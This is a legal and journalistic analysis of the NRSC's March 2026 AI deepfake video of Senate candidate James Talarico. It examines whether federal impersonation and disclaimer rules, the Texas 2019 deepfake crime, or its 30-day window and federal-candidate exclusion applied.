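# Which election rules applied to the NRSC's AI video of James Talarico

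## The March 2026 video and the rules that might have applied

On 11 March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) posted an 85-second video of James Talarico, a Texas state representative and the Democratic nominee for the US Senate. In it Talarico appears to read his old tweets to the camera and congratulate himself on them. He never filmed it; the NRSC used artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate his face and voice. The video is a deepfake, which is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered by software, of a real person saying or doing something they never said or did.

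The NRSC is a party committee that raises money and campaigns to elect Republicans to the Senate. It is legally distinct from any candidate it helps. When it posted the video, Republicans had not yet chosen an opponent for Talarico. He had won his primary the week before, but Senator John Cornyn, whom the NRSC backed, and Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, still faced each other in a runoff on 26 May.

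Several rules that might have covered the video depend on details of its script, particularly which words were Talarico's own.

### Talarico's words and the NRSC's

The NRSC printed a transcript in its press release. A narrator opens by announcing "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets" and closes by saying the reading is over. In between, the synthetic Talarico reads five excerpts and comments on them as he goes. Daniel Dale's CNN report, *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, dates the last tweet to 2013 and the others to 2021.

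| What the synthetic Talarico reads from real tweets | Year | What the NRSC added |
|---|---|---|
| "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." | 2021 | Before: "Oh I remember this one." After: "So true, so true." |
| His office was the first at the Texas Capitol to put pronouns on its business cards, as a welcome to trans Texans. | 2021 | Before: "Oh I love this one too!" |
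| Christians used scripture to justify bullying trans kids, and he told them that "in my faith, God is non-binary." | 2021 | Before: "Oh this one is touching." |
| "There but for the grace of God go I." As a white man he was open to "the same radicalization," but he had learned about diversity young. | 2021 | After: "Should have been a preacher." |
| A video reminded him of being the only teenage boy at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004. | 2013 | Before: "Oh and best for last!" |

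Talarico did write the tweets, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reports in *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026) and Loreben Tuquero reports in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (2026), a piece for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. But Dale found no evidence that Talarico ever said any of the six added remarks, which total thirty words.

The tweets are evidence of what Talarico thought in 2013 and 2021, but the thirty words of remarks present him to viewers as delighted with all of it in 2026. The real Talarico was more guarded. After the primary, the Texas Tribune reported, he told The New York Times that he still held the principles behind the comments but "probably would have said them differently."

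The NRSC also cut context, as attack ads do with or without AI. The line about radicalized white men comes from a thread that Talarico wrote after a gunman killed eight people at three Atlanta spas in March 2021. According to Fox News, which reported on the thread months before the video appeared, the line followed a short list of victims: Black churchgoers, Mexican American shoppers and Asian Americans at a spa. The Texas Tribune reported that Talarico's next tweet linked to an article about a Department of Homeland Security report from Donald Trump's first term, which found that white supremacist extremists were the deadliest domestic terror threat. The video leaves out the list and the report. It also splits the thread in two, so "the same radicalization" comes directly after the line about God being non-binary. A viewer may not connect the phrase with mass shootings, which the video never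 mentions.

Talarico typed the accurate lines in the script, but he did not stand in front of a Texas flag and read them out with a smile. Whether the video is false therefore depends on what a rule tests. Most of the script would pass a test of whether the quotations are accurate, though the thirty added words would not. If the rule instead asks whether he really said these things on camera, the whole performance is a fabrication.

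### The face, the voice and the label

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who specializes in digital forensics, told Dale that the face and voice were "very good." He noticed a slight mismatch between sound and picture but otherwise found the video "hyper-realistic," and he doubted that most people would immediately know it was fake. *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*, a Bulwark article by the Democratic strategist Max Flugrath, points out that the text of each tweet covers Talarico's mouth, where a mismatch would show, while he reads. This may have made the video more convincing. The text also gives careful viewers some help in telling the quotations from the chatter between them.

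Other features suggest comedy. A second voice repeats "White men" and "White boy" after the synthetic Talarico says them. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes this voice as a whisper, while Flugrath describes it as a deep, hollow echo. A scream from a TikTok meme about painful failures follows the Planned Parenthood tweet. Together with the "dramatic reading" frame, these features make it plain that someone is mocking Talarico, but not that the man on the screen is synthetic, since a real politician could perform his own tweets as a joke.

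Only the video's AI label, a notice that content was made or altered with AI, does so. According to Dale, the words "AI GENERATED" appear in small text in the bottom right corner, above the NRSC's logo, for about three seconds soon after the start. They stay there in smaller, fainter text for more than a minute while the synthetic Talarico speaks. The slightly larger, darker version returns for the last five seconds. The label is therefore on screen for almost all of the 85-second video, and in its more legible form for about eight seconds.

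Farid thought the label fell well short of proper disclosure because an average person scrolling through X or YouTube would not notice it. He missed it himself on first viewing, although he analyzes fakes professionally. His experience is no substitute for a test on ordinary viewers. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, viewed the label more favorably. She told Dale that it reflected a shift among campaigns from using synthetic media covertly to using it openly, with viewers knowing what they are seeing. The NRSC was more open than some. Cornyn's campaign had shown a primary rival, Representative Wesley Hunt, in fake scenes with no AI label. The NRSC also announced its use of AI in the press release, though people who see a video in a social media feed seldom read the press release.

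That release says the video "includes an AI disclaimer." But in American campaign law, "disclaimer" usually means a sponsor disclaimer, which is a notice of who paid for or authorized an ad, such as "Paid for by" followed by a committee's name. A sponsor disclaimer doesn't indicate whether the content is real, and a video can have either kind of disclaimer without the other. The NRSC's transcript contains no spoken sponsor disclaimer, and the reporters who described the visuals mentioned the logo but no written sponsor disclaimer.

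### Where the NRSC posted it

The NRSC posted the video on its X account, Common Dreams reported. *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, also says the video was tweeted. Farid's mention of YouTube suggests that it ran there too, which would fit the committee's earlier practice, but this is an inference.

The only confirmed distribution of the video is an unpaid post on X, and it is unknown whether anyone paid to spread it further. Many advertising rules apply only to content that a platform is paid to show. The first report, the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026), called the video a "digital ad," as did the NRSC, but political committees also use that phrase for free posts. Neither gave a budget or named a platform that had sold ad space. Tuquero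 cited figures from Meta's public ad archive for later AI ads from a different group, but gave none for the NRSC's video.

### "Real words": the defense and the objections

A source familiar with the NRSC's thinking told Dale that the video used Talarico's real words, that "all we have done is visualize them for voters using a modern tool," and that the committee had stayed "within all legal and ethical parameters." Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, said Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words."

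This defense has some force for the five excerpts, since campaigns often quote opponents' old statements and nobody disputes the wording. But it does not cover the thirty words that Talarico never wrote, and when Dale raised those, his source had no comment. The assurance about legal parameters, as Dale quoted it, did not include the name of any law. Farid did not accept the defense even for the genuine tweets. Seeing a candidate read them "lands differently" from seeing the text, he said, and one can reasonably call the effect deceptive.

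The committee had made the same argument five months earlier. On 17 October 2025, during a federal government shutdown, it posted a 30-second deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, on X and YouTube. Schumer had told the politics site Punchbowl News that "Every day gets better for us." Punchbowl had published the remark only as text, according to *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), an NPR report carried by WUFT. The NRSC had a synthetic Schumer say it repeatedly. In its release, the NRSC spoke of "visualizing" the comment, and Rodriguez said the words were Schumer's own. A small transparent watermark in the corner read "AI GENERATED," and YouTube added its own notice about altered or synthetic content. Farid objected at the time that the committee could have laid the quotation over a photograph, a familiar technique that fabricates nothing.

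The Schumer video also included invented material. It ends on a fabricated close-up of Schumer with a wide grin, according to Thomas Beaumont's Associated Press report *GOP turns Schumer print quotes into AI-generated video*, but the synthetic Schumer spoke only words that the real one had said. The NRSC went further with Talarico, producing more than a minute of lifelike speech that included new sentences. By April it had made more than half a dozen AI spots against Democrats, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), and Republicans were describing such ads as cheaper and easier to produce than traditional ones.

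Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, told Dale that the candidates in the Republican primary were scared of Talarico and were "making deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans." Ennis did not distinguish the candidates from the party committee that had released the video. In the statements that Dale and the Washington Examiner printed, the campaign accused its opponents of misleading voters but did not say that anyone had broken a law.

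Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the deepfake "a disgrace" and said the NRSC should take it down. He said voters have no realistic way to tell such a video from real footage, and that the watermark was "all but invisible" and closer to an admission of wrongdoing than to an effort at transparency. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote on X that such deepfakes were "dangerous and wrong" and asked for new legal protections for all Americans as well as politicians. Public Citizen also wanted new law, including a federal ban on deceptive political deepfakes and a requirement to label AI content prominently, but it held that the government could also act under an existing statute.

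### Where a rule could come from

Journalists mostly described a gap in regulation. Reuters wrote in March that no federal regulation constrained the use of AI in political messaging, and Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that some campaigns disclosed their use of AI although they did not have to. Those statements fit rules written specifically for AI, but they do not settle whether an older, more general rule applied to the NRSC's video.

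The search for applicable rules begins with federal law because a US senator holds federal office, even though voters in a single state elect them. States run registration, balloting and counting, but Congress regulates the money and much of the advertising in campaigns for federal office, chiefly through the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971. That act displaces, or preempts, some state law on the same matters. A Texas rule that clearly covers an ad in a race for governor may therefore not cover the same kind of ad in a Senate race.

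Two federal statutory provisions might have applied to the video. One requires sponsor disclaimers on certain political communications, and the other prohibits fraudulent misrepresentation, which means falsely claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these laws and enforces them in civil cases, can also issue regulations or explain how it interprets the existing text. Public Citizen had asked the FEC to treat deceptive AI content as fraudulent misrepresentation.

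In 2019, the Texas legislature created a crime specifically for political deepfakes and limited it to the 30 days before an election. X and YouTube had policies on synthetic media, which bind account holders as terms of service and which the companies can enforce by labeling or removing posts. Defamation law, which is separate from election law, covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. Enforcing it would require a lawsuit by Talarico himself, not action by an agency or prosecutor.

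## Federal campaign law before AI: impersonation and sponsor disclaimers

Federal law has banned some forms of campaign impersonation since the 1970s. In *Statement of Reasons*, Dickerson and Trainor, two Republicans then on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), traced the ban to the Senate committee that investigated Watergate. The committee wanted to bar "any individual" from fraudulently posing as a candidate's representative to interfere with an election. Congress chose narrower wording, and in 2002 it added a second part about fundraising. The current statute is 52 U.S.C. 30124, *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021). The FEC's regulation, 11 CFR 110.16, repeats it almost verbatim. The FEC's official explanation of that regulation, *Disclaimers, Fraudulent Solicitation, Civil Penalties, and Personal Use of Campaign Funds* (2002), is a useful guide to how the agency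 understands both the statute and the regulation.

| Element | Part (a) | Part (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can break it | A candidate for federal office, or a candidate's employee or agent | Any person, including a committee |
| The false claim | That the offender, or a committee the offender controls, speaks, writes or acts for another candidate or a party, or for their employees or agents | That the offender speaks, writes or acts for any candidate or party, or for their employees or agents |
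| Further condition | The matter is damaging to the candidate or party falsely represented | The purpose is to solicit contributions or donations |
| State of mind | Fraud | Fraud |

Each part also forbids the people it covers from willfully and knowingly joining a scheme to do the same thing. The wording applies whatever technology is used, and the Federal Election Commission's interpretive rule *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) later confirmed this for AI.

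Part (b) covers the NRSC but does not apply to this video, because the script does not ask for money. Even a donation button beside the video would probably not have changed that, judging by an earlier case against the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the NRSC's counterpart for House races. From August 2013 the NRCC ran about 35 websites, most with titles such as "Ann Kirkpatrick for Congress." The sites attacked the candidates they were named after, and nearly all took donations for the NRCC. In the Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report*, the agency's lawyers recommended pursuing the NRCC for using candidates' names in the titles. But they rejected the one complaint that alleged fraudulent solicitation, because a notice at the foot of each page identified the NRCC as the sponsor and the text plainly opposed the candidate. Two Republican commissioners,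 Petersen and Hunter, agreed with the lawyers on that point in their *Statement of Reasons*. The commissioners split 2–2 on the charges and then closed the file 4–0, according to the Federal Election Commission's *MUR #6802* (MUR stands for "matter under review," the agency's term for an enforcement case).

### Whether the NRSC was a candidate's agent

Part (a) better fits an attack on an opponent. But the NRSC is not a candidate, so it could violate part (a) only as a candidate's agent.

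Even groups that want the statute to cover deepfakes accept this limit. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy (2023), two nonprofits that urged the FEC to apply part (a) to AI, conceded that it appeared not to cover the same fraud by a super PAC or any other group that no candidate authorizes or controls. Public Citizen conceded the same in its *Comment to FEC*, written in support of its own petition. The FEC seems to agree. In December 2022 it asked Congress to extend the ban to "all persons purporting to act on behalf of candidates," which would hardly have been necessary if part (a) already covered everyone. Congress had widened the ban in 2002 after similar requests, but only for fundraising.

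A party committee is closer to candidates than a super PAC is, since it may legally plan and pay for some advertising with them, so someone could argue that it acts as a candidate's agent. Section 110.16 does not define "agent," but the FEC's rules on coordinated spending, at 11 CFR 109.3, define it as a person with actual authority, express or implied, to do certain things for someone else. For a candidate, those things include requesting an ad or taking a material part in decisions about it. This definition formally belongs to a different part of the regulations, and a court might apply the general law of agency instead. Under either approach, whether the NRSC was an agent would depend on something a candidate had said or done.

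If the NRSC was acting for a candidate, the obvious one was Cornyn, though he was not yet the nominee. The NRSC's backing does not show that Cornyn authorized it to do anything. A complainant would need evidence, such as a request for the video from his campaign or its help with the script, and press accounts of the video described none. Part (a) does not require the candidate behind an impersonation to be the target's direct opponent, so in theory the NRSC could have been acting for any Republican senator running in 2026, but the same kind of evidence would be missing.

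The Federal Election Commission also wrote in its 2002 explanation that a candidate does not "authorize" a party's ad merely because the party paid for it out of its allowance for coordinated spending; the candidate has to approve the ad. The passage concerns sponsor disclaimers, but it would be odd to hold that a candidate who had not authorized an ad had nevertheless made it through an agent.

If a candidate's campaign staff had made the video, part (a) would have covered them. It did cover Cornyn's staff, who made the fake scenes of Wesley Hunt.

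### Whether the video spoke for Talarico

If evidence of agency did turn up, the NRSC would have only a weak defense under the requirement that the matter be damaging, because the FEC presumes harm from the nature of the communication. Talarico's victory in November would be no defense either, since a violation does not depend on who wins. The main dispute would be over the phrase "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for or on behalf of" another candidate.

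Public Citizen thinks the phrase covers deepfakes. It argues that the maker of a deepfake speaks "for" an opponent by putting false words in the opponent's mouth, and hides who is really talking. The group distinguishes this from ordinary lying. If a rival says that Talarico believes something foolish, voters know that a rival is talking and Talarico can correct the record, but if Talarico seems to say it himself, he can only deny what people think they saw. Yet the same comment describes the spreading of political deepfakes as "currently legal in federal elections," so even Public Citizen seems to have thought the FEC still had to adopt its reading.

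The Institute for Free Speech (2024), which opposed Public Citizen's petition, takes the phrase to be about who is behind a message. Its example is an ad from Smith's campaign that purports to come from Jones's campaign. The institute argues that false content in an ad from an openly identified sponsor is a matter for defamation law. The statute's grammar supports this reading, because the offender must misrepresent "himself," or a committee he controls, as speaking for someone else. The NRSC never presented itself as working for Talarico. It posted the video on its own X account with its own logo in the corner.

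The FEC's example of a violation falls somewhere between the two readings. In it, a candidate distributes letters containing statements that damage an opponent and fraudulently attributes them to that opponent. The candidate writes as the opponent, not as someone working for the opponent, which is close to what the NRSC did with Talarico's face and voice. The NRSC's logo makes the comparison weaker, because the forged letters don't name their real source. The video would match the example well if the NRSC had posted it from an account made to look like Talarico's.

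How much the logo and the AI label matter depends on whether viewers need to know who issued the video or that Talarico does not really appear in it. In a 2018 policy statement, as Public Citizen summarizes it, Lee Goodman, then a Republican commissioner, looked for a false identity for the speaker, the lack of an adequate disclosure, believability and an intent to deceive. An honest notice of who issued a message would normally defeat a charge of fraud, unless the message itself contradicted the notice. Public Citizen objects that such a notice does not help with a deepfake, because viewers can know that the NRSC circulated a video and still think that Talarico appears in it. It accepts that a "sufficiently prominent" AI label would remove the fraud altogether. On its reading, the NRSC's defense would therefore rest on the faint label that Farid missed, while on the institute's reading the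 logo would probably be enough.

Past cases mostly favor the NRSC. Shortly before the 1992 election, voters in Idaho received postcards written as if by Larry LaRocco, their Democratic congressman. In one, "LaRocco" promises to think of the reader while "having lunch with my favorite lobbyist" and then asks for a vote. LaRocco's campaign manager complained to the Federal Election Commission about both the NRCC and the campaign of the Republican candidate, Rachel Gilbert (Federal Election Commission, 1992). The commission found no reason to believe that they had broken the law. Its lawyers later wrote that a disclaimer disclosed who was responsible for the content of the "negative, satirical postcards."

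The postcard case is the nearest thing to a precedent for the Talarico video, since there too a Republican party committee wrote first-person words for a Democrat to mock him. It is weak authority on whether part (a) covers party committees at all, because the disclaimer was enough to resolve the complaint. Two differences would help Talarico. A postcard is easier to recognize as a spoof than a lifelike face, and the postcards had a disclaimer, while the video seems to have had only a logo. But the missing disclaimer may not matter much, because Dickerson and Trainor wrote that even a technically deficient disclaimer rules out fraudulent misrepresentation as long as the speaker's identity is clear.

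The commission has penalized a campaign that did hide its role. In 1998 Adrian Plesha, who managed Charles Ball's campaign for a House seat in California, ran what the Federal Election Commission's *General Counsel's Report #17* (2004) describes as a scheme to deceive voters. The case, the commission's *MUR #4919*, bears the name of an "East Bay Democratic Committee." Ball's campaign admitted violating both the impersonation ban and the disclaimer rule and paid a $24,000 civil penalty, according to a letter from the commission. Plesha pleaded guilty to making false statements to the agency and received three years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 160 hours of community service, the commission reported. Because Plesha was the candidate's own campaign manager, the case did not require a broad reading of the word "agent."

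A disclaimer does not always protect the sender. In a case against a respondent named Tuchman, the FEC found reason to believe a violation had occurred even though the envelope of a fundraising letter carried a disclaimer, because the letter inside appeared to come from a group affiliated with the Democratic Party. A viewer who misses faint type in the corner of a video is much like a recipient who throws the envelope away. Still, the NRSC's logo was in the video itself, and the FEC would probably have cleared the committee on this record. A court might be more receptive to Public Citizen's argument, but would not need to consider it unless someone first showed that the NRSC was acting for a candidate.

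### Sponsor disclaimers and the definition of "public communication"

The sponsor-disclaimer rule, in 52 U.S.C. 30120 and 11 CFR 110.11, applies directly to political committees, so it raises no question of agency. Since the 2002 changes took effect, a committee has had to put a disclaimer on every "public communication" it pays for. Other people and groups need one only on certain messages, such as those that expressly urge a vote for or against a candidate or ask for contributions. The Talarico script does neither, but that doesn't exempt the NRSC, which is a political committee.

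When no candidate has authorized a committee's ad, the disclaimer must identify the committee that paid, give its street address, telephone number or web address, and state that no candidate or candidate's committee authorized the ad. But the runoff was unsettled, and before the party has a nominee, an ad charged to its coordinated-spending allowance needs to identify only the payer. It is unclear how the NRSC accounted for the video's cost, so either disclaimer could have been correct.

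Both versions are for public communications, which include broadcast, cable and satellite, newspapers, magazines, billboards, mailings of more than 500 pieces, phone banks and "any other form of general public political advertising." In 2002 the FEC left the internet out of this definition, although it separately required disclaimers on mass emails and on political committees' own websites. After a federal court rejected the blanket exclusion, the commission in 2006 added ads that someone pays to place on another person's website. It updated the definition in December 2022 to add paid placements on another person's digital device, application or advertising platform, effective March 2023.

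The distinction comes from the word "advertising." A sponsor who buys time on a television station or space on a website pays for access to somebody else's audience, while a person who posts to their own followers does not. A rule that covered every political post would also burden many people who spend little or nothing on their posts. But the test is whether anyone paid for placement, regardless of the account holder's size or wealth or the cost of producing the video, so a national party committee's free post is exempt just as a private citizen's is.

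The NRSC's free post of the Talarico video on X was therefore not a public communication and did not need a sponsor disclaimer. The NRSC's own website needs a disclaimer whatever videos appear there, but an account on a platform that another company owns is not obviously a committee's "website." A 2015 FEC advisory opinion that Petersen and Hunter cite could support extending the website rule to committees' X accounts, because it applied one of the agency's rules to a super PAC's website and social media accounts alike, but that rule concerned the use of candidates' names in titles.

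If the NRSC had paid X or YouTube to show the video as an ad, the disclaimer rule would have applied. Under the 2022 rule, viewers must be able to see the disclaimer without clicking on anything, and in a video it must stay on screen for at least four seconds. It is less clear whether the rule covers paying to boost an existing post. In 2022 the commissioners considered adding content "promoted for a fee" to the definition, but they left those words out and asked for further comments.

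A missing disclaimer on a paid ad might not have led to a penalty either. The commission dismissed a case against Rand Paul's campaign committee over a communication that had no disclaimer but gave recipients enough information to identify who paid for it. The NRSC could have made the same argument about its logo. The Federal Election Commission's *MUR #7698* records a more recent 3–3 split among the commissioners on a proposal to dismiss a disclaimer complaint against the Republican National Committee with a letter of caution.

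### What a disclaimer would have told viewers

With a full disclaimer, viewers would have learned that the NRSC paid for the video and that no candidate had authorized it. The logo and X account name already identified the sponsor to anyone who knew what the NRSC was. Attack ads made from genuine footage of an opponent carry the same authorization line, so it would not have shown that the video was fake, although a careful viewer might have wondered why Talarico was performing in an ad he had not approved.

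The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024), a briefing from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, says that disclaimer requirements appear to apply to AI ads, but that sponsors do not have to tell the audience that content is AI-generated. The NRSC therefore included an AI notice that federal disclaimer rules did not require, and it seems to have left out the sponsor disclaimer that those rules require on paid ads.

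### False statements in federal campaign ads

Neither the impersonation ban nor the disclaimer rule prohibits an ad merely because it says something false about an opponent. The Federal Election Campaign Act has no general requirement that ads be true, and the First Amendment would limit any attempt to add one. According to the Institute for Free Speech, a campaign that objects to a false ad normally sends a cease-and-desist letter to the sponsor and the stations carrying it, and a more determined candidate sues for defamation.

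The thirty words that the NRSC invented for Talarico do not affect whether the video met the disclaimer rule. They matter to the impersonation ban only as evidence that the NRSC was speaking in his place, because a false statement about an opponent is not enough to violate the ban. In an older case, Foglietta, advertising included altered versions of an opponent's disclosure reports and unsubstantiated attacks, but it carried a disclaimer, and the FEC found no reason to believe that the sponsors had violated the ban.

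## The Texas deepfake crime of 2019 and its limits

The federal impersonation ban probably did not cover the NRSC's video, mainly because the NRSC is not a candidate and there is no evidence that it acted for one. Section 255.004(d) of the Texas Election Code does not have that restriction. It makes it a crime for any "person" to make and publish a political deepfake, and in Texas codes "person" normally includes organizations. It also covers fabricated video directly, so a prosecutor would not have to argue about whether the NRSC was speaking "for" Talarico. But it applies only within 30 days of an election, and it is in a part of the code that does not apply to candidates for federal office.

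### How Senate Bill 751 became law

Senator Bryan Hughes, a Republican, filed Senate Bill 751 in February 2019. In his statement of intent, printed in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), he warned that anyone could now generate a video of a person saying things they never said, and that public discourse would become harder to trust. He thought a complete ban on the technology would probably be unconstitutional, but that Texas could pass a narrow law about elections, where he saw the greatest threat.

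The bill met almost no opposition. A Senate committee approved it 9–0, and the full Senate passed it 31–0 on 17 April. The House passed an amended version 141–3 on 22 May, and the Senate accepted the amendment 30–0 three days later, according to the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019). LegiScan's *TX SB751* (2019) lists two Republican sponsors and one Democrat. The law took effect on 1 September 2019 and made Texas the first state to criminalize political deepfake videos, as Route Fifty reported in *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos*.

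The Senate committee's text, Hughes (2019), *S.B. No. 751*, covered only a video "created with artificial intelligence." The House removed that phrase from the definition of a deepfake, as the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* explains, so the crime also covers fakes made with ordinary editing software. The Senate's version also oddly required the video itself to appear, "with the intent to deceive," to show something unreal. The enacted law instead requires that the person who created the video intended to deceive.

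### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A person commits the crime by creating a "deep fake video" and causing it to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election, "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election." The Texas Election Code's *Regulating Political Advertising and Campaign Communications* defines a deep fake video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that seems to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality." Conclusions about how these words apply to the NRSC's video rest on the text and on general Texas rules for reading criminal statutes, so they are predictions about what a court would do.

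Intent to injure a candidate would be the easiest element to prove. The NRSC exists to help Republicans win Senate seats, and it released the video to attack a Democratic nominee. The accuracy of the tweets would not help the NRSC on this element, since a committee can intend to damage a candidate with his own words. Talarico's victory would not help it either, because the crime requires only an intent to harm a candidate or affect the result.

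The statute joins creating the video and causing its publication with "and," so the same person must do both. X users who reposted the video therefore did not commit the crime by sharing it, although Route Fifty's report suggested that a Texan who merely spread a video made elsewhere would be liable. The NRSC posted the video itself, and it could still be responsible if a contractor made it, because Texas law treats a person who directs someone else to commit an offense as a party to it.

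The NRSC says it used Talarico's "real words," but the definition concerns an action that never occurred, and he never gave the performance shown in the video. The thirty added words strengthen the case, though a prosecutor might not need them. A defense lawyer could reply that speaking is not an "action." Both legislative analyses describe deepfakes as showing people saying or doing things, while the enacted definition mentions only actions. Still, reading aloud is an action in ordinary English, and exempting speech would exclude the kind of political deepfake that Hughes described.

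The crime is a Class A misdemeanor. Route Fifty reported that the maximum sentence for an individual is one year in jail and a $4,000 fine. A committee cannot go to jail, so the NRSC itself would have faced a fine if convicted.

### The AI label and the intent to deceive

The harder factual question would be whether the NRSC created the video with intent to deceive, which a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt. The statute has no exception for labeled videos, so the words "AI GENERATED" would not automatically protect the committee, but they would be evidence of what the video's makers intended.

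The NRSC could point out that the label stayed on screen for almost the whole video and that its press release disclosed the use of AI. A committee trying to pass the video off as real would have little reason to do either. The prosecutor could answer that the label was smallest and faintest while the synthetic Talarico was speaking, which is when viewers most needed it. Hany Farid did not notice the label, which would support the argument that it did little to prevent deception. But that would not prove that the NRSC wanted viewers to miss it.

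The definition links the intent to deceive with the appearance of an action that did not happen, so the most natural reading is that the deception is about making viewers believe Talarico really gave the performance. A prominent label would correct that belief. Viewers might still not know that the NRSC had written the remarks between the tweets, since the narrator introduces all of it as a reading of Talarico's own posts. A prosecutor could call that deceptive too, but would be relying on a broader meaning of "deceive" than the definition seems to require.

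Senate Bill 893, a later proposal, would have created an affirmative defense for deepfake images clearly labeled as altered. Public Citizen argued that such a label would "make clear that its creator did not intend to deceive viewers." The group is unlikely to say the same of the NRSC's label, which Public Citizen's co-president called "all but invisible." In one respect, the existing law is more favorable to the committee than the bill would have been. A defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defense, but under the 2019 law the NRSC could use even a poor label to raise a reasonable doubt, and a jury might well have had such doubt on this evidence.

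### The 30-day window

None of this matters if the crime did not apply when the NRSC posted the video on 11 March 2026. The relevant elections were as follows.

| Election | Date | Distance from 11 March | Start of the 30 days before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party primaries | 3 March | 8 days earlier | 1 February |
| Republican runoff | 26 May | 76 days later | 26 April |
| General election | 3 November | 237 days later | 4 October |

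The NRSC posted the video in March, 46 days before the runoff window opened and 207 days before the November one. With gaps that large, the method of counting days doesn't change the result. Dale wrote for CNN that the law applies only in the month before an election, and on that ordinary reading the NRSC did not commit the crime by posting the video when it did.

However, the statute applies "within 30 days of an election" and does not include the word "before." People often use "within" a number of days of an event to mean either side of it, and the video appeared eight days after the primary in which Talarico won his nomination. The statute also refers to "an election" without requiring that it be the one the video is meant to influence. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the video was intended to injure Talarico in November and was published within 30 days of the March primary, which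 would seem to satisfy the wording of the provision.

Section 255.002 of the same chapter, which limits what broadcasters can charge for political ads, gives this argument some support. It applies during the 45 or 60 days "preceding" certain elections. Lawyers often argue that different words in neighboring sections were meant to say different things. But the advertising-rate section dates from 1987 and the deepfake crime from 2019, so the wording may differ only because different people drafted them.

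The two-sided reading also produces strange results. It would make the video criminal on 11 March, almost eight months before the general election, but lawful on 11 September, when only 53 days remained. Legislators trying to protect elections from last-minute fakes would have little reason to treat the weeks after a primary as more dangerous than the weeks before early voting. Hughes's statement of intent also describes videos made to affect the outcome of an election, which a video cannot do once the election is over.

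The Court of Criminal Appeals, Texas's highest court for criminal cases, held in *Boykin v. State* (1991) that judges should follow the plain meaning of a statute unless the wording is ambiguous or would lead to absurd results that the legislature could not have intended. A prosecutor would call the 2019 law's wording plain, and the NRSC would call it at least ambiguous.

A judge who found both readings of "within 30 days of" reasonable would have to adopt the one that clears the NRSC. The Texas Government Code's *Construction of Statute or Rule Involving Criminal Offense or Penalty* requires judges to resolve an ambiguity in the definition of a crime in favor of the accused. The provision excludes offenses in the Penal Code and the Controlled Substances Act, but it covers the Election Code. The title of a 2015 bill analysis in the Texas Legislative Reference Library, *Codifying the rule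 of lenity for statutes outside of Penal Code*, indicates that the provision codifies the rule of lenity, the old principle that people should not go to prison because of a doubtful reading of the law.

### A video left online until October

A prosecutor could also argue that the date of the original post does not matter. The crime covers causing a video to be "published or distributed," and a website arguably distributes a video each time somebody plays it. If the video was still on the NRSC's account on 4 October, people could still watch it during the 30 days before the general election.

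The theory has some practical appeal, because a campaign could otherwise post a deepfake 31 days before an election and leave it to circulate until the polls closed. But the legislature used explicit language elsewhere in the chapter when it wanted to cover material already in circulation. Section 255.001, the sponsor disclosure rule, forbids a person to "continue to use" an ad that lacks the required disclosure, and it has separate provisions for people who try to remove or correct signs. The deepfake provision contains nothing similar.

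Leaving a post online is also a failure to act, and the Texas Penal Code normally makes an omission a crime only where a law creates a duty to act. The deepfake law creates no duty to take a video down. The rule of lenity would again favor the NRSC. The answer could change if the NRSC reposted the video or paid to promote it after 4 October, because either would be a new act of distribution inside the window. The same reasoning would apply between 26 April and 26 May if the runoff counted as "an election" under the deepfake law, although Talarico was not on the runoff ballot.

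Two neighboring offenses have no time limit. Section 255.004(a) covers agreements to publish political advertising that "purports to emanate from a source other than its true source," and section 255.005 prohibits people from misrepresenting their own identity in campaign material. Neither fits the video well, because the NRSC did not hide that it was the source.

### The exclusion of candidates for federal office

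Even a deepfake of Talarico posted the day before the November election might not have been a crime under the 2019 Texas law, because he was running for the US Senate and the law may not cover federal races. Most press accounts of the law leave this out. Dale gave the 30-day limit and the maximum jail term but did not mention a problem with federal races. A June Common Dreams article about a different AI ad against Talarico described the law as limited to state races but cited no provision for this.

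The deepfake crime is in title 15 of the Texas Election Code, *Regulating Political Funds and Campaigns*. Under section 251.006, in the title's opening chapter, title 15 "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government." The one exception is that such a candidate must give the Texas Ethics Commission, the state's campaign-finance agency, copies of documents that federal law requires the candidate to file.

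On a narrow reading, this section exempts federal candidates from title 15's duties and penalties, but not other people who attack them. The NRSC is not a candidate, so it could still commit the deepfake crime. The wording gives this reading a good deal of support. The section exempts "a candidate," and a legislature that wanted to exclude federal races could easily have written "an election" or "a campaign" for federal office. The exception about filing documents also concerns a candidate's own obligations.

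The definition of "candidate" supports the same conclusion. Title 15 defines a candidate as anyone who takes deliberate steps to gain nomination or election to "public office," without restricting that to state or local office. Talarico was therefore a candidate in the ordinary statutory sense, and an attack on him could be an attempt to "injure a candidate." The legislature would have had little need to exempt federal candidates if the definition had never covered them.

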